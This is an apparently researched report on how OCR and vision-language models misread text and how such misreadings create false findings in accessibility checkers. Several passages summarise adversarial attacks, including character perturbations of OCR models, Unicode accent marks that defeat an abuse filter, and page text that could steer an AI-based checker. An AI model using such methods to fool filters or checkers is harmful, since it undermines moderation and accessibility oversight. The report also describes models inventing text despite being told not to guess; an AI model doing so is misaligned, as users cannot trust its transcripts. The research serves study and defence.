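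In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, a paper from the 2020 computer-vision conference CVPR, Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked five models that read words cropped from photographs. Three read slice by slice, like Tesseract. The other two write one character at a time, basing each on the image and the characters already written. The attack worked on both designs. With full access to a model, it changed two chosen characters in the model's reading of more than 99% of images, for example making it read "2003" as "2020".

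The attacks again succeeded far less often on other models. Attacks computed on one of the five models fooled the other four 10% to 23% of the time on average. On Baidu's commercial reader, the rates were 21% to 27% across 800 images. Xu and colleagues don't say how many of these images Baidu misread before the attack, so some of those errors may not have been caused by it.

An attacker can also change the text before it becomes an image. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes combining marks that add an accent to the preceding letter. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used these marks to attack a filter for abusive comments. The filter first drew each comment as an image and read it with TrOCR, a Microsoft text reader. This step was meant to stop attacks that use invisible characters, which change a text file but not what people see.

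Boucher and colleagues' program tried random placements of the accents, kept those that did the most damage and combined them into new ones. It needed only the system's output, not its weights. With five accents per comment, the filter's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. In a survey of 194 people, each of 12 accented sentences was correctly judged as abusive or not by at least 80% of respondents. They recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text, which stops this attack completely, but some languages need the marks to distinguish words.

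All of these readers date from 2023 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The 2026 attacks described earlier changed how commercial vision-language models captioned pictures. Replacing one chosen word in a long transcript is a different task, because the rest of the transcript has to stay the same.

### When a likely word beats the letters

A reader can also output the wrong word without any attack if it gives too much weight to what the text probably says. This expectation is called a language prior. Bayes' rule shows how a prior combines with the evidence in the image:

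P(word | pixels) is proportional to P(pixels | word) × P(word)

Suppose a smudged form contains the surname "Marten", and the only other candidate is "Martin". The pixels fit "Marten" four times as well as "Martin", but "Martin" is 49 times as common in the reader's training text.

| Word | Fit to the pixels | Prior | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marten | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
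| Martin | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.196 | 0.92 |

The reader outputs "Martin", although the pixels match "Marten" better. If forms really contain the two names in these proportions, this is the best guess, and it will be right for most smudged forms. But the mistakes will mainly affect people with the rarer name.

Clear print should reverse the result. If the pixels fit "Marten" 999 times as well as "Martin", the final probability of "Marten" is about 0.95. This calculation gives three predictions about vision-language models, although they don't carry it out explicitly. They should rarely replace clear text with a familiar word, but they should do so more often when the text is blurred, and more often when the familiar word is much more common than the printed one. Tests support the last two predictions but not the first.

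### Real words and meaningless strings

*When Semantics Mislead Vision* describes a simple test of the first prediction. The researchers changed signs reading "MOTEL" and "PULL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULLa", and models still gave the original words. They also split the pictures in two existing tests by whether they contained meaningful text. The models read meaningful text well but often replaced meaningless strings with plausible words.

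The researchers then built a harder test, TextHalu-Bench, from 1,730 samples in seven public collections. They chose images with isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, and asked models either to transcribe the text or to answer a question about it. People scored 96.8 on a scale that combines precision and recall. GPT-4o scored 45.3, and Qwen2.5-VL, a much smaller open model with 3 billion weights, scored 48.3. These models are now several generations old. The test also includes many images with covered letters, low contrast or unusual fonts, so part of the gap may come from models failing to make out the letters rather than from guessing.

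To find out where the errors arise, the researchers compared two probabilities at each layer of the language model:

tendency to err = P(wrong piece of text) ÷ (P(wrong piece) + P(right piece))

Layers that gave more attention to the part of the picture with text tended to have lower values. In some cases a middle layer favoured the correct text and the final layer didn't. The researchers therefore combined the output of the layer that attended most to the text, weighted 0.1, with the final layer's output, weighted 0.9. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8 without retraining. Another model, LLaVA-NeXT, gained only 0.6 points. The improvement suggests that the correct letters are sometimes still available inside the model, but most of the errors remained.

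### Misleading surroundings

A picture can also make one word seem more likely than another. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this in September with 781 generated pictures for *When VLMs Trust Context*. Each shows a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the correct spelling, such as "ieopard" on a sign about leopards. A red outline marks the word, and the models were told to report only the text inside it. The researchers sorted the answers into exact copies, corrections to the usual spelling, and other errors.

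All 15 models corrected some clearly printed words, at rates from 8.5% to 58.5%, with an average of 26.4%. The table shows results for four models, including those after the researchers painted everything outside the outline grey or moderately blurred the word.

| Model | Copied exactly | Corrected | Corrected, grey surroundings | Corrected, blurred word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 18.4% |
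| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 29.6% | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.5% | 44.4% | 24.3% | 51.5% |

The word's pixels were identical in the clear and grey versions, so the surroundings must have caused many of the corrections. But grey paint removes clutter and other writing as well as the scene's meaning. Cheng and colleagues therefore placed the same patch of text in two scenes, one suggesting the usual spelling and one suggesting that the text should be copied exactly. Across 150 pairs and 11 models, corrections averaged 11.2% in the first kind of scene and 6.9% in the second. This smaller difference is better evidence of the effect of the scene's meaning, although the scenes also looked different.

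Models still corrected some words when there was no scene, as we would expect if they relied on a language prior. The researchers used a small language model, which never saw the pictures, to measure how much more likely the usual spelling was than the printed one. Models corrected 20.5% of the words in the fifth of pictures where this difference was smallest, and 38.0% in the fifth where it was largest. They also corrected long words more often, changing 14.3% of words with four or five letters and 45.0% of those with ten or more. A long word with one wrong letter still contains plenty of evidence for the usual spelling.

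Models can also correct a misspelled word by confusing similar letters, without guessing from language. They corrected 59.8% of the words in which a lower-case "i" had replaced an "l" or vice versa, and these letters are easy to confuse by shape alone.

Extra reasoning didn't help the Qwen models. At two of three sizes, the versions trained to reason before answering wrongly corrected words 17 to 18 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions did. At the largest size, the rates were almost the same. Given the printed string "uher", one model wrote the right letters in its reasoning but answered "usher".

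Cropping the picture to the marked word cut GPT-5.2's corrections from 29.6% to 5.6%, partly because the crop also enlarged some of the words. Training can also help. A small Qwen model copied 67.9% of the words exactly before training on 300 pairs of clear and blurred pictures, and 82.4% afterward.

These pictures were designed with spelling that conflicts with the scene, so the rates don't apply to ordinary signs, most of which are spelled correctly. The commercial models in the table also have newer versions.

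### Damaged documents

A text reader should leave a gap where a character is unreadable. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test of this called KIE-HVQA. Its 400 questions are about identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with blur or other damage added over parts of the answers. The model must report clear characters, report and flag those that are damaged but recognisable, and put a space in place of any that nobody could recognise.

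In the example "Beautiful", the "e" is partly covered and the "t" and "i" are completely hidden, so the correct output is "Beau  ful", with two spaces. A text reader that fills in the missing letters has identified the word but reported characters it couldn't have read. This may be useful with an ordinary word, but a text reader that does the same with an identity number is making up digits.

The score for each answer is

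1 − (number of single-character edits needed to correct it ÷ length of the longer text)

"Beautiful" needs two edits and has nine characters, so it scores 1 − 2/9 = 0.78.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
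| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained for the task | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The training used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for sorting the characters correctly as well as for the final text. The model's scores on ordinary text-reading tasks stayed almost unchanged.

However, damage alone can't explain the other models' low scores. GPT-4o did worse on clear characters than on unclear ones, and it reads clear text well in other tests. The other models probably struggled partly because sorting characters into categories is an unusual task, which only the last model had practised. The results show that training can teach a model to leave gaps, but they don't measure how often the models without that training invented characters.

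### Text in two layers

Overlapping text causes a different kind of error. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images with two letters in each position, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people and six models read the images at two sizes. The table shows the share of texts that they transcribed perfectly when the models had no hint about the layers.

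| Reader | Outlines, 512 × 512 pixels | Shading, 512 × 512 pixels | Shading, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.7% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Shrinking the image erases the thin outlines, and the models then read the shaded letters about as well as people do. Apparently they can't do this while the sharper letters are visible. It may be worth also running the reader on a smaller copy of a stamped or watermarked page, though the experiment covered only one style of lettering.

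The researchers also tried telling the models that there were two texts, how to separate them, and not to guess. No model got more than 1% of the shaded texts right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reported two texts for nearly every image, but its second one was never completely correct. Most of these second texts had nothing to do with the shading, while some contained a few of the shaded letters and guesses for the rest. Asking a model for text it can't read may therefore lead it to invent some, even when it is told not to guess.

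### A low error rate can hide invented names

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its character error rate (CER):

CER = (wrong characters + missing characters + extra characters) ÷ characters in the correct text

Character error rate (CER) counts every character equally. Misreading "Pérez" as "Gómez" on a page of 2,000 characters takes three edits to correct, which gives a CER of 0.15%. A page of the same length with 30 misplaced commas and accents has a CER of 1.5%, ten times as high, but it may still identify the right person.

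*When Low CER is Not Enough* shows why wrong words matter in a Uruguayan archive, most of it from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Investigators and historians use such records to identify victims and reconstruct what happened to them. The researchers tested conventional text readers and vision-language models on 175 pages scanned from microfilm. They ran all the models locally because the wider archive contains private information.

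| Reader | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model for documents | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| DocTR | Conventional | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median character error rate (CER) but a higher mean than DocTR, because it transcribed most pages very accurately and failed badly on a few. For example, if 90% of pages had a CER of 1.7% and the rest had 96%, the mean would be 11.1%. Vision-language models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same text endlessly, often after a long row of dots.

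These failures do at least raise the CER, but a changed name barely affects it. The researchers found that models had replaced the names of people and countries with others that fitted the sentence, in most cases even though the print was clear. Models also added names to lists and corrected spelling mistakes without flagging them, though a historian may want to keep the original spelling.

When a region was too damaged to read, most models produced plausible words, even when instructed to write "[ilegible]" (Spanish for "illegible") instead of inventing text. Different models invented different words for the same region, so comparing transcripts from two models could expose some inventions. However, models with similar training may make the same guess.

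The researchers found these errors by examining individual transcripts and don't report how often each kind occurred. They recommend marking important items in advance, such as names, dates and reference numbers, and scoring them separately. If a page has 20 names and the text reader changes one, the error rate for names is 5%, however low the CER is.

### Licence plates

Misreading one character on a licence plate can produce a real plate that belongs to another car, in which case checking the format won't catch the error. The surrounding characters rarely help a plate reader correct it either, since a plate with a 2 is usually as plausible as one with a 7.

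Suppose a text reader gets each character right 99.5% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its character error rate (CER) is about 0.5%, but it reads a seven-character license plate perfectly only 0.995⁷ = 96.6% of the time. If cameras read 100,000 plates a day, about 3,450 readings will be wrong. If one in 5,000 of those wrong readings matches a plate on a police list, there will be about five false matches a week. If the cameras also correctly identify five listed cars a week, about half of all matches will be false, despite the low CER.

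A police officer can catch many of these errors by comparing the plate reading with the photograph before stopping the car. The car's make and colour are a more independent check, because misreading the plate doesn't affect them.

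## How does a misreading become an accessibility finding?

An accessibility checker must decide which rules apply to each item on a page, and several WCAG rules treat text and pictures differently. If the checker relies on vision software to tell the two apart, a misreading can make it apply the wrong rule or skip the right one. The result usually shows the rule's name, a severity and the flagged item, so a finding caused by an arrow misread as text looks much like a finding about text that really is unreadable.

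### Four rules about text and pictures

WCAG consists of numbered requirements called success criteria, each at level A, AA or AAA. Laws usually require levels A and AA. Four of the criteria at these levels depend on whether something is text.

| Criterion | Level | Requirement | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | A | A text alternative that serves the same purpose as the picture | Decoration, which screen readers must be able to skip |
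| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | AA | A contrast of 4.5:1 between text and background, or 3:1 for large text | Logos, decoration, inactive controls, incidental text in a picture |
| 1.4.5 Images of Text | AA | Real text instead of a picture of text | Logos, images the user can customise, text whose exact appearance is essential |
| 1.4.11 Non-text Contrast | AA | A contrast of 3:1 for controls and for graphics that people need to understand | Logos, inactive controls, graphics whose exact appearance is essential |

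The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes WCAG, explains the criterion for text alternatives in *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*. The guide gives the example of a picture of the world used as a link. Its alt text might be "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's site. Software that analyzes only the pixels can't determine which is correct.

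For text contrast, large means at least 18 point, or at least 14 point if bold. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* derives the 4.5:1 threshold from an older standard, which set 3:1 as the minimum for ordinary vision. People with 20/40 vision lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5, so they need 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The threshold is exact, so a ratio of 4.499 fails.

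Criterion 1.4.5 exists because people with low vision may need to change the size, font or colours of text, which they can't do in a picture. Alt text that repeats the words doesn't solve this problem, since it mainly helps people who use screen readers. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.5 Images of Text (Level AA)* defines text as a sequence of characters that software can identify and that expresses something in human language. By this definition, the "B" and "I" on formatting buttons are symbols.

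### Text that breaks no rule

Text in a picture often breaks neither 1.4.3 nor 1.4.5. W3C exempts incidental text, such as a street sign in a photograph, from the contrast requirement. Logos are also exempt, but other text in a company's brand colours isn't.

ACT Rules' *HTML graphics contain no text*, a set of test cases for criterion 1.4.5, shows how much these exemptions matter. It has eight examples that pass and four that fail. Five of the passing examples contain text:

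- a photograph of Times Square
- a title in old-fashioned lettering, shown to illustrate the lettering
- the W3C logo
- book covers that decorate a bookshop's page
- two buttons with the letter "A", for changing the text size

One failing example is a picture of a button that reads "Press me". Its alt text is also "Press me", but the page could have used real text.

A checker that detected text perfectly and reported every image containing it would report nine of the twelve examples. Four of those reports would be right, a precision of 44% without any misreading. The examples deliberately cover the exemptions, so this figure doesn't measure precision on ordinary websites. It does mean that a better text detector can't make this check reliable without some way to judge what the text is for.

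### The grey arrow

The contrast ratio between two colours is

(L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula

L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B

Green has the largest weight because it contributes most to how bright a colour looks. A program calculates R, G and B from the stored pixel values. It divides each stored value by 255 to get v and then, for all but very dark values, calculates ((v + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4.

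Take a grey arrow with the colour code #808080 on a white background. The code means that red, green and blue are all 128.

1. Dividing by 255 gives v = 0.502.
2. The conversion gives ((0.502 + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4 = 0.216 for each colour.
3. The three weights add up to 1, so L is also 0.216.
4. White has a luminance of 1, so the ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.266 = 3.95.

Whether 3.95 is enough depends on what the arrow is.

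| What the checker takes the arrow to be | Required ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A graphic that people need to understand | 3:1 | Pass |
| Large text | 3:1 | Pass |
| Normal-sized text | 4.5:1 | Fail |
| Decoration | None | No requirement |

The misreading changes the result only if the contrast ratio is at least 3 and below 4.5. On a white background, that covers 30 of the 256 shades of grey, from #777777 to #949494. Darker arrows pass either way and lighter ones fail either way, although the checker cites the wrong criterion for those failures. The misreading affects a wider range of greys for decorative bullets. They have no contrast requirement, so reading one as normal-sized text produces a false failure for every grey lighter than #767676.

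A checker can apply the wrong contrast rule even when the software identifies the character correctly. W3C shows two buttons made with real characters, an "X" for closing something and a ">" that serves as an arrow. Both have a contrast just above 3:1, and both pass because they act as symbols. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.11 Non-text Contrast (Level AA)* likewise treats an arrow that shows whether a menu is open as a graphic. If a text reader reports the ">" and the checker then requires 4.5:1, the button will wrongly fail.

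### Axe DevTools Mobile

Deque, an accessibility company, sells Axe DevTools Mobile, a checker for phone and tablet apps. Deque's *Color Contrast* describes the rule that tests criterion 1.4.3 on Apple devices and rates its impact as "Serious". The rule runs Apple's Vision framework, which includes OCR, on the area of the screen an element occupies. If Vision finds text, the rule compares the text's colour with the colour behind it. On Android, many of the checker's rules use Google's text detector, ML Kit.

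Deque uses text detection to make sure that users can see the text it tests, since an app's code may also contain hidden text, such as text that another element covers. But errors in detection can then affect the rule's results. Deque's *Axe DevTools Mobile June 17, 2026 Release Notes* (2026) lists three problems with detection, and its *Axe DevTools Mobile September 8, 2026 Release Notes* (2026) lists the same three and a fourth.

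| On the screen | What goes wrong | Effect on the contrast result |
|---|---|---|
| A back arrow, bullet or decorative symbol | OCR takes it for text | The rule runs where there is no readable text and may report a false failure |
| Text on a gradient, on a small screen or in a small font | The rule can't find the text's colour and compares two background colours | False failure |
| Text in the same colour as its background | The detector finds no text | The rule never runs |
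| Text on an iPad that OCR finds in some scans but not others | The detector misses it in one scan | A failure may disappear from one scan to the next |

A text detector can mistake icons for letters because both have even strokes and strong contrast. Deque describes such misreadings as occasional, without giving a rate, and calls them "a known characteristic of OCR, not a bug in the rule". Deque is right about the cause, but the failure is reported under the rule, so a developer may not know that OCR was involved. Deque's workaround is to switch the rule off for the affected element or for the whole app, but the second option also hides every real contrast failure.

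The gradient problem can affect text that is easy to read. Black text on a background that fades from white to a pale grey, #E0E0E0, has a contrast of at least 15.9:1 everywhere. If the rule treats one end of the gradient as the text colour, it compares the two ends with each other and gets 1.3:1, which is a clear failure.

Text that matches its background causes the opposite error. White text on white has a ratio of 1:1, the lowest possible, and gets no contrast result. This is reasonable if a designer hid the text on purpose, because WCAG sets no contrast requirement for text that nobody can see. But white text on white can also be a mistake, for instance in an app that handles dark mode badly. Deque's checker for websites marks such cases as "incomplete" and flags them for manual review, according to Deque University's *Elements must meet minimum color contrast ratio thresholds*. The mobile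 checker may also miss very faint text, since low contrast makes text harder to detect, although Deque mentions only identical colours.

The rule may also measure colours less accurately than the calculation for the arrow suggests. W3C advises testers to take colours from a page's code, because font smoothing can make thin strokes look fainter on screen. Deque's rule seems to take colours from the screen instead, and Deque warns that small text and small devices give unreliable results because they have too few pixels.

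### "Treat any Vision-based rule failure as valid"

That is the September advice for iPads, where Vision doesn't always return the same text for the same screen. Deque says the inconsistency affects only whether a rule runs, and that any failure the rule reports is accurate. But the same notes describe failures reported on arrows that contain no text and failures from comparing two background colours, so not every reported failure can be accurate.

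Deque may have meant only to warn developers against assuming that a failure is false because it appears in one scan and not in the next. Vision may have missed the text the second time. That warning is sound, but a misread arrow can also appear in one scan and not in the next, so a developer can't tell from this pattern alone whether the failure is real.

Deque also recommends scanning again to catch rules that didn't run. Suppose scans are independent, and Vision finds a real label in 80% of them and misreads a certain arrow as text in 10%. Over three scans, it has a 99% chance of finding the label at least once and a 27% chance of misreading the arrow at least once. Repeating the scan finds more real failures, but anyone who treats every failure as valid also collects more false ones.

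In its description of the Color Contrast rule, Deque more cautiously says that results on complex backgrounds may need manual checking, and tells users to measure the two colours with a colour picker and enter them in a contrast calculator. This would expose the gradient error but not necessarily the arrow error, because a developer who didn't first ask whether the arrow is text would measure 3.95:1, see that it is below 4.5:1 and confirm the failure.

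Deque's *Rules & Remediation* describes the company's mobile checker as having "a commitment to zero false positives". The contrast rule is designed in line with that goal, since it gives no result when it finds no text, but Deque's own list of known false positives shows that the checker has not met it.

A finding can be wrong even when nothing was misread. On Android, a button may display "GB" while the screen reader announces "gigabytes", as Deque recommends. The Label at Front rule, which compares the visible label with the start of the announcement, can still report this as a failure.

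### Ally's two text checks

Ally, from the education software company Anthology, checks the materials that universities put online for their courses. Anthology's *Ally Accessibility Checklist* has four checks for image files.

| Problem | WCAG reference | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The image can induce seizures | 2.3 | Severe |
| The image has no alternative description | 1.1.1 | Major |
| The image has text that isn't in the description | 1.4.5 | Minor |
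| The image has contrast issues | 1.4.3 and 1.4.6 | Major |

The last two concern text. Criterion 1.4.6 is the AAA version of the contrast rule and requires 7:1 for normal text. Anthology says the checklist is based on level AA but doesn't give the ratio that Ally applies to images. Dark grey text such as #666666, which has a contrast of 5.7:1 on white, would pass at AA but fail at AAA.

In 2020, Ally used OCR for the missing-text check. That year, *Ally 1.46*, from Blackboard, which then offered Ally, announced that the check would no longer count towards the accessibility score because a description doesn't need to include all the text in an image and OCR "isn't 100% accurate". Anthology now lists the check as a minor issue but doesn't explain how Ally finds the text, so it may or may not still use OCR.

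Ally's check also differs from the criterion it cites, 1.4.5, which requires real text instead of a picture of text. The check tests whether the image's description includes the text. The "Press me" button fails the criterion but should pass the check, because its description has the same words. A photograph of students in front of a named building passes the criterion, but Ally might flag it if the description omits the name. Both errors can occur even when the software reads every word correctly.

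University of Puget Sound's *Fixing Accessibility Issues in Images* warns staff that Ally sometimes flags missing text "even when it is not actually a problem" and asks them to use their judgment. It doesn't say whether Ally detected text that wasn't there or flagged real text that the description didn't need. It also warns that staff who increase an image's contrast can't be sure the new version will pass Ally's check.

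In June 2025, Sharon Austin complained in Ally's user forum that its contrast check applies a rule about images of text to pictures in general, mentioning art, medical images and a photograph of her dog. The wording of the rule supports her, since criterion 1.4.3 covers only text and images of text. Some users may also have understood Ally's check more broadly. Ohio State University's *Image Remediation* tells instructors that images need enough contrast for people to read any text and distinguish the elements.

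The complaint doesn't include any flagged pictures, so the cause is unclear. Ally may have mistaken part of a picture for text, as a text detector does with a fence. It may have found real but incidental text, such as a name on a dog's collar, and ignored the exemption. Or it may measure the contrast of a whole picture without looking for text. Someone could test this by uploading a faint photograph without text and the same photograph with a word added in strong contrast.

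### What people do about the flags

Universities have started telling staff which flags they can leave unfixed. Austin Community College's *Blackboard Ally* allows low contrast in decorative headers, announcement graphics and branding materials, unless it affects teaching text or required materials. This guidance deals with many false findings, but it exempts more than WCAG does. The date in an announcement graphic is information, and W3C says that brand guidelines don't exempt any text except logos. Staff who are used to false alarms could therefore dismiss some correct findings.

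GSU's *What to do if an image with informative text gets flagged*, written for the university's web editors, exempts an image of a professor in front of a whiteboard if the writing doesn't matter to the page, but not a banner that contains information. For images with incidental text, editors can mark the image as decorative or use the alt text to indicate to accessibility checkers that the text isn't needed.

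The second option could make the page worse, because a blind visitor would hear text meant for a checker. If the image is only decoration, W3C treats any alt text on it as a failure of criterion 1.1.1, so an editor who added alt text in response to the false finding would introduce an actual failure.

A checker may compare the text it detects in an image with the image's description. If it misreads the carving on a picture frame as "SSS", it reports that the description lacks this text. An instructor who adds "SSS" to clear the finding passes the software's mistake on to blind students.

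### BrowserStack's word count

BrowserStack, a software testing company, has a rule for phone apps, based on criterion 1.4.5, with a severity of "Serious". Its *Images with text* shows a sample report in which the field detectedWordCountInImage gives the number of words the software found in each flagged image.

The word count helps a developer compare images, but it doesn't show whether the words are actually in the image or matter. Three false words read from brickwork give the same count as "Closed on Monday". A one-word logo may have the same count as a picture of a button, though only the button breaks the rule.

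BrowserStack lists exceptions for logos, charts, graphs and symbolic characters, and asks developers to decide whether the text in an image conveys important information. It also offers an AI agent that classifies images as decorative, informative or containing essential text, then looks for an accessible equivalent. This takes the text's purpose into account, which a word count can't do. BrowserStack doesn't report how often the agent is right, but it labels the AI results so people can review them.

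### When a wrong description passes

All these checkers can report a fault that isn't there. Vision software can also hide a real fault, because the usual test for criterion 1.1.1 checks only whether alt text exists. GitHub's *Your alt text passes automated checks. That doesn’t mean it’s any good* explains that this is deliberate, because teams switch off quality checks that raise false alarms. The file name "IMG_2847.png" therefore passes as alt text. It still breaks the guidelines, because under W3C's *Technique F30* an alternative fails if it can't replace the picture without losing information.

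GitHub also cites a 2026 survey in which the accessibility organisation WebAIM checked the home pages of a million popular websites. The survey found that 16.2% of the images had no alt text, and 10.8% of the rest had uninformative alt text, such as "image" or a file name.

To catch more alt text problems, GitHub built a plugin with five fixed rules that flag missing alt text, file names, unfinished placeholders, single generic words, and text repeated on neighbouring images. The plugin doesn't analyse the picture itself. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a clock with a sticky note reading "taxi", and an automatic captioning tool is misled by the word, as CLIP was by similar notes.

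| Alt text | Test for existence | GitHub's five rules | Criterion 1.1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IMG_2847.jpg | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A taxi | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A clock with a note reading "taxi" | Pass | Pass | Pass, if it suits the page |

GitHub acknowledges that the five rules can't catch alt text that is "fluent and wrong", which is the kind of mistake a captioning model tends to make. Before such tools existed, an instructor with no time to write descriptions left them blank, and a checker could detect that they were missing. A wrong automatic description removes that finding, although a blind student may be worse off with "a taxi" than with no description.

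Ally lets instructors generate an image description by clicking a button. Anthology says the descriptions come from Microsoft's Azure AI Vision. It encourages instructors to review and edit them, and Ohio State University tells its staff that they must. Review protects against misreadings only if someone compares the description with the picture, so it is weakest when an instructor has hundreds of images to fix.

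Marking an image as decorative is even quicker. Anthology's *Harnessing the Power of AI to Maximize Efficiency* reports that users in the United States choose this fix over writing a description for more than a third of the images Ally identifies. Some of those images really are decorative, but Anthology doesn't say how many. A chart marked as decorative passes the check, but a screen reader skips it.

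GitHub's plugin has an optional check that gives a vision model the image itself, its alt text, the page title, the nearest heading and up to 600 characters of nearby text. In the first version, the model suggested new wording even for good alt text, so every image produced a finding. The developers then made the model follow four ordered steps and told it to accept the author's choices, which made the results more consistent.

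The optional check can still raise false alarms, and it can miss images. If an image fails to load, for instance because it is behind a login, the plugin records the error and moves on, so the page may show no problems even though the image was never checked. A word that misled the captioning tool might also mislead a checker built on the same software. GitHub's plugin, for example, can use Azure AI Vision to read text in images, and Ally's description tool comes from the same service.

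### Misreadings that users hear

Some screen readers run text recognition themselves, so its output can reach a blind user without going through a checker. VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, has an option for this. It can be very useful when an image has no alt text, but it can also override the decision of the person who made the page.

Hawryluk (2023, *AX*) filed a bug report about a photograph of a van in Apple's Safari browser. The photograph was marked as decorative, so VoiceOver should have skipped it, but it read out text that appeared to come from the van's door. When he moved to a link containing the picture, VoiceOver sometimes read the link's address and sometimes the recognised text. He traced this to Live Text, Apple's feature for reading text in images. When he asked for an update two months later, no one from Apple had explained or fixed the behaviour.

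*How to prevent VoiceOver from reading text INSIDE an image?*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, describes a related problem for iPhone app developers. The image is a purple square with the word "Foo" on it. VoiceOver in iOS 18 and 26 reads the developer's full description, then beeps and reads "foo", so the beep at least separates the recognised text from the description. The developer later found that users can turn this off in VoiceOver's settings, and concluded that the choice should probably stay with them.

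In *VoiceOver Text Recognition Announcing Hidden Labels*, another discussion on the forum, the image contains no text. The developer had placed two text labels on top of it, hidden them from VoiceOver and put their words in a single description. VoiceOver read the description, then read the labels' words again as if they were part of the image. An Apple engineer replied that this didn't sound right and asked for a bug report.

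In all three cases the text was on the screen, and the mistake was to announce it when the author had already described it or had chosen to leave it out. None of the reports shows VoiceOver reading words in a texture that contained none. If its text recognition did this, a user who couldn't see the picture would have no easy way to notice.

### Deliberate attacks on checkers

None of these sources describes anyone deliberately deceiving an accessibility checker, but GitHub warns that its optional check could be deceived. The model behind the check receives titles, headings and other text from the page, and the page's owner could include text written to steer its answer. GitHub requires the model to answer in a fixed format, but notes that this limits only the form of the answer, not the reasoning behind it.

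The attacks on text readers and vision-language models suggest that someone could also attack a checker through its images. A website's owner has more control than most attackers because they can change every pixel of those images. But an owner who wants to hide a missing description hardly needs an adversarial perturbation, since marking the image as decorative or adding any plausible phrase will pass the usual check.

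## How far can false findings move an accessibility or compliance score?

The effect of false findings on a score depends on how many there are and on the formula that turns findings into a score. Many findings will be false if few of the images contain text, as in the earlier example of 200 photographs. Suppose a checker looks for text in 1,000 images, 40 of which contain it. Its detector finds text in 95% of the images that have it and wrongly reports text in 5% of those that don't.

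| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text present (40) | 38 | 2 |
| No text present (960) | 48 | 912 |

Only 38 of the 86 flags (44%) are right. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would raise about 10 wrong flags instead of 48, and 80% of its flags would be right.

In these figures, a flag is correct whenever the image contains text. But if half of the 40 images show logos or street signs, which WCAG exempts, only 19 of the 86 flags (22%) concern a possible violation.

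### How often checkers are wrong

Several research teams have measured how many of a checker's reports are correct and how many of the real problems it finds. Axe is Deque's checking engine, which many other products use, and WAVE is another widely used checker. The newer tools in the table use language models, except in the InterA11y row, which combines 65 fixed rules from eleven conventional checkers.

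| Test | Checker | Reports that were correct | Real problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) | Axe | 90% | 36% |
| | The researchers' AI tool | 56% | 86% |
| *ScreenAudit* (2025), Android apps | Axe | 81% | 17% |
| | The researchers' AI tool, average over several prompts | 72% | 69% |
| *A11yLTLNav* (2026), navigation failures | Axe | 94% | Not given |
| | WAVE | 50% | Not given |
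| | An AI agent | 57% | Not given |
| | The researchers' tool | 89% | Not given |
| *InterA11y* (2026), problems that depend on interaction | Combined rules | 70% | 34% |

In the InterA11y test, on average, 36.4% of the conventional checkers' reports were false, and only axe made no false reports. Axe also did well in the other tests, but it made few reports. In the A11yLTLNav test, it made 18, compared with 68 for WAVE and 276 for the AI agent.

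The percentages depend on how each team decided what was correct. For A11yLTLNav, two of the researchers reviewed every report. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* compares each tool's findings with existing audit reports, so a real problem that the auditors missed counts as a false finding. The AI tool's precision may therefore be higher than 56%. None of these tests shows how many errors came from misread images. Axe tests a web page mainly through its code, so its good results don't show how reliable OCR-based rules are.

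Estimates of the share of problems that automated tools can find also vary. The UK Department for Education's *False positives* gives a figure of around 30% to 40%. *Accessibility score*, by Cypress, which makes software-testing tools, cites a Deque study to say that the tools can find up to 57% of the issues that manual audits typically identify. The lower figures in the table come partly from harder tests, which include problems that appear only when someone operates a menu. By any of these estimates, a page with no findings may still have many barriers.

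### Counting items or counting rules

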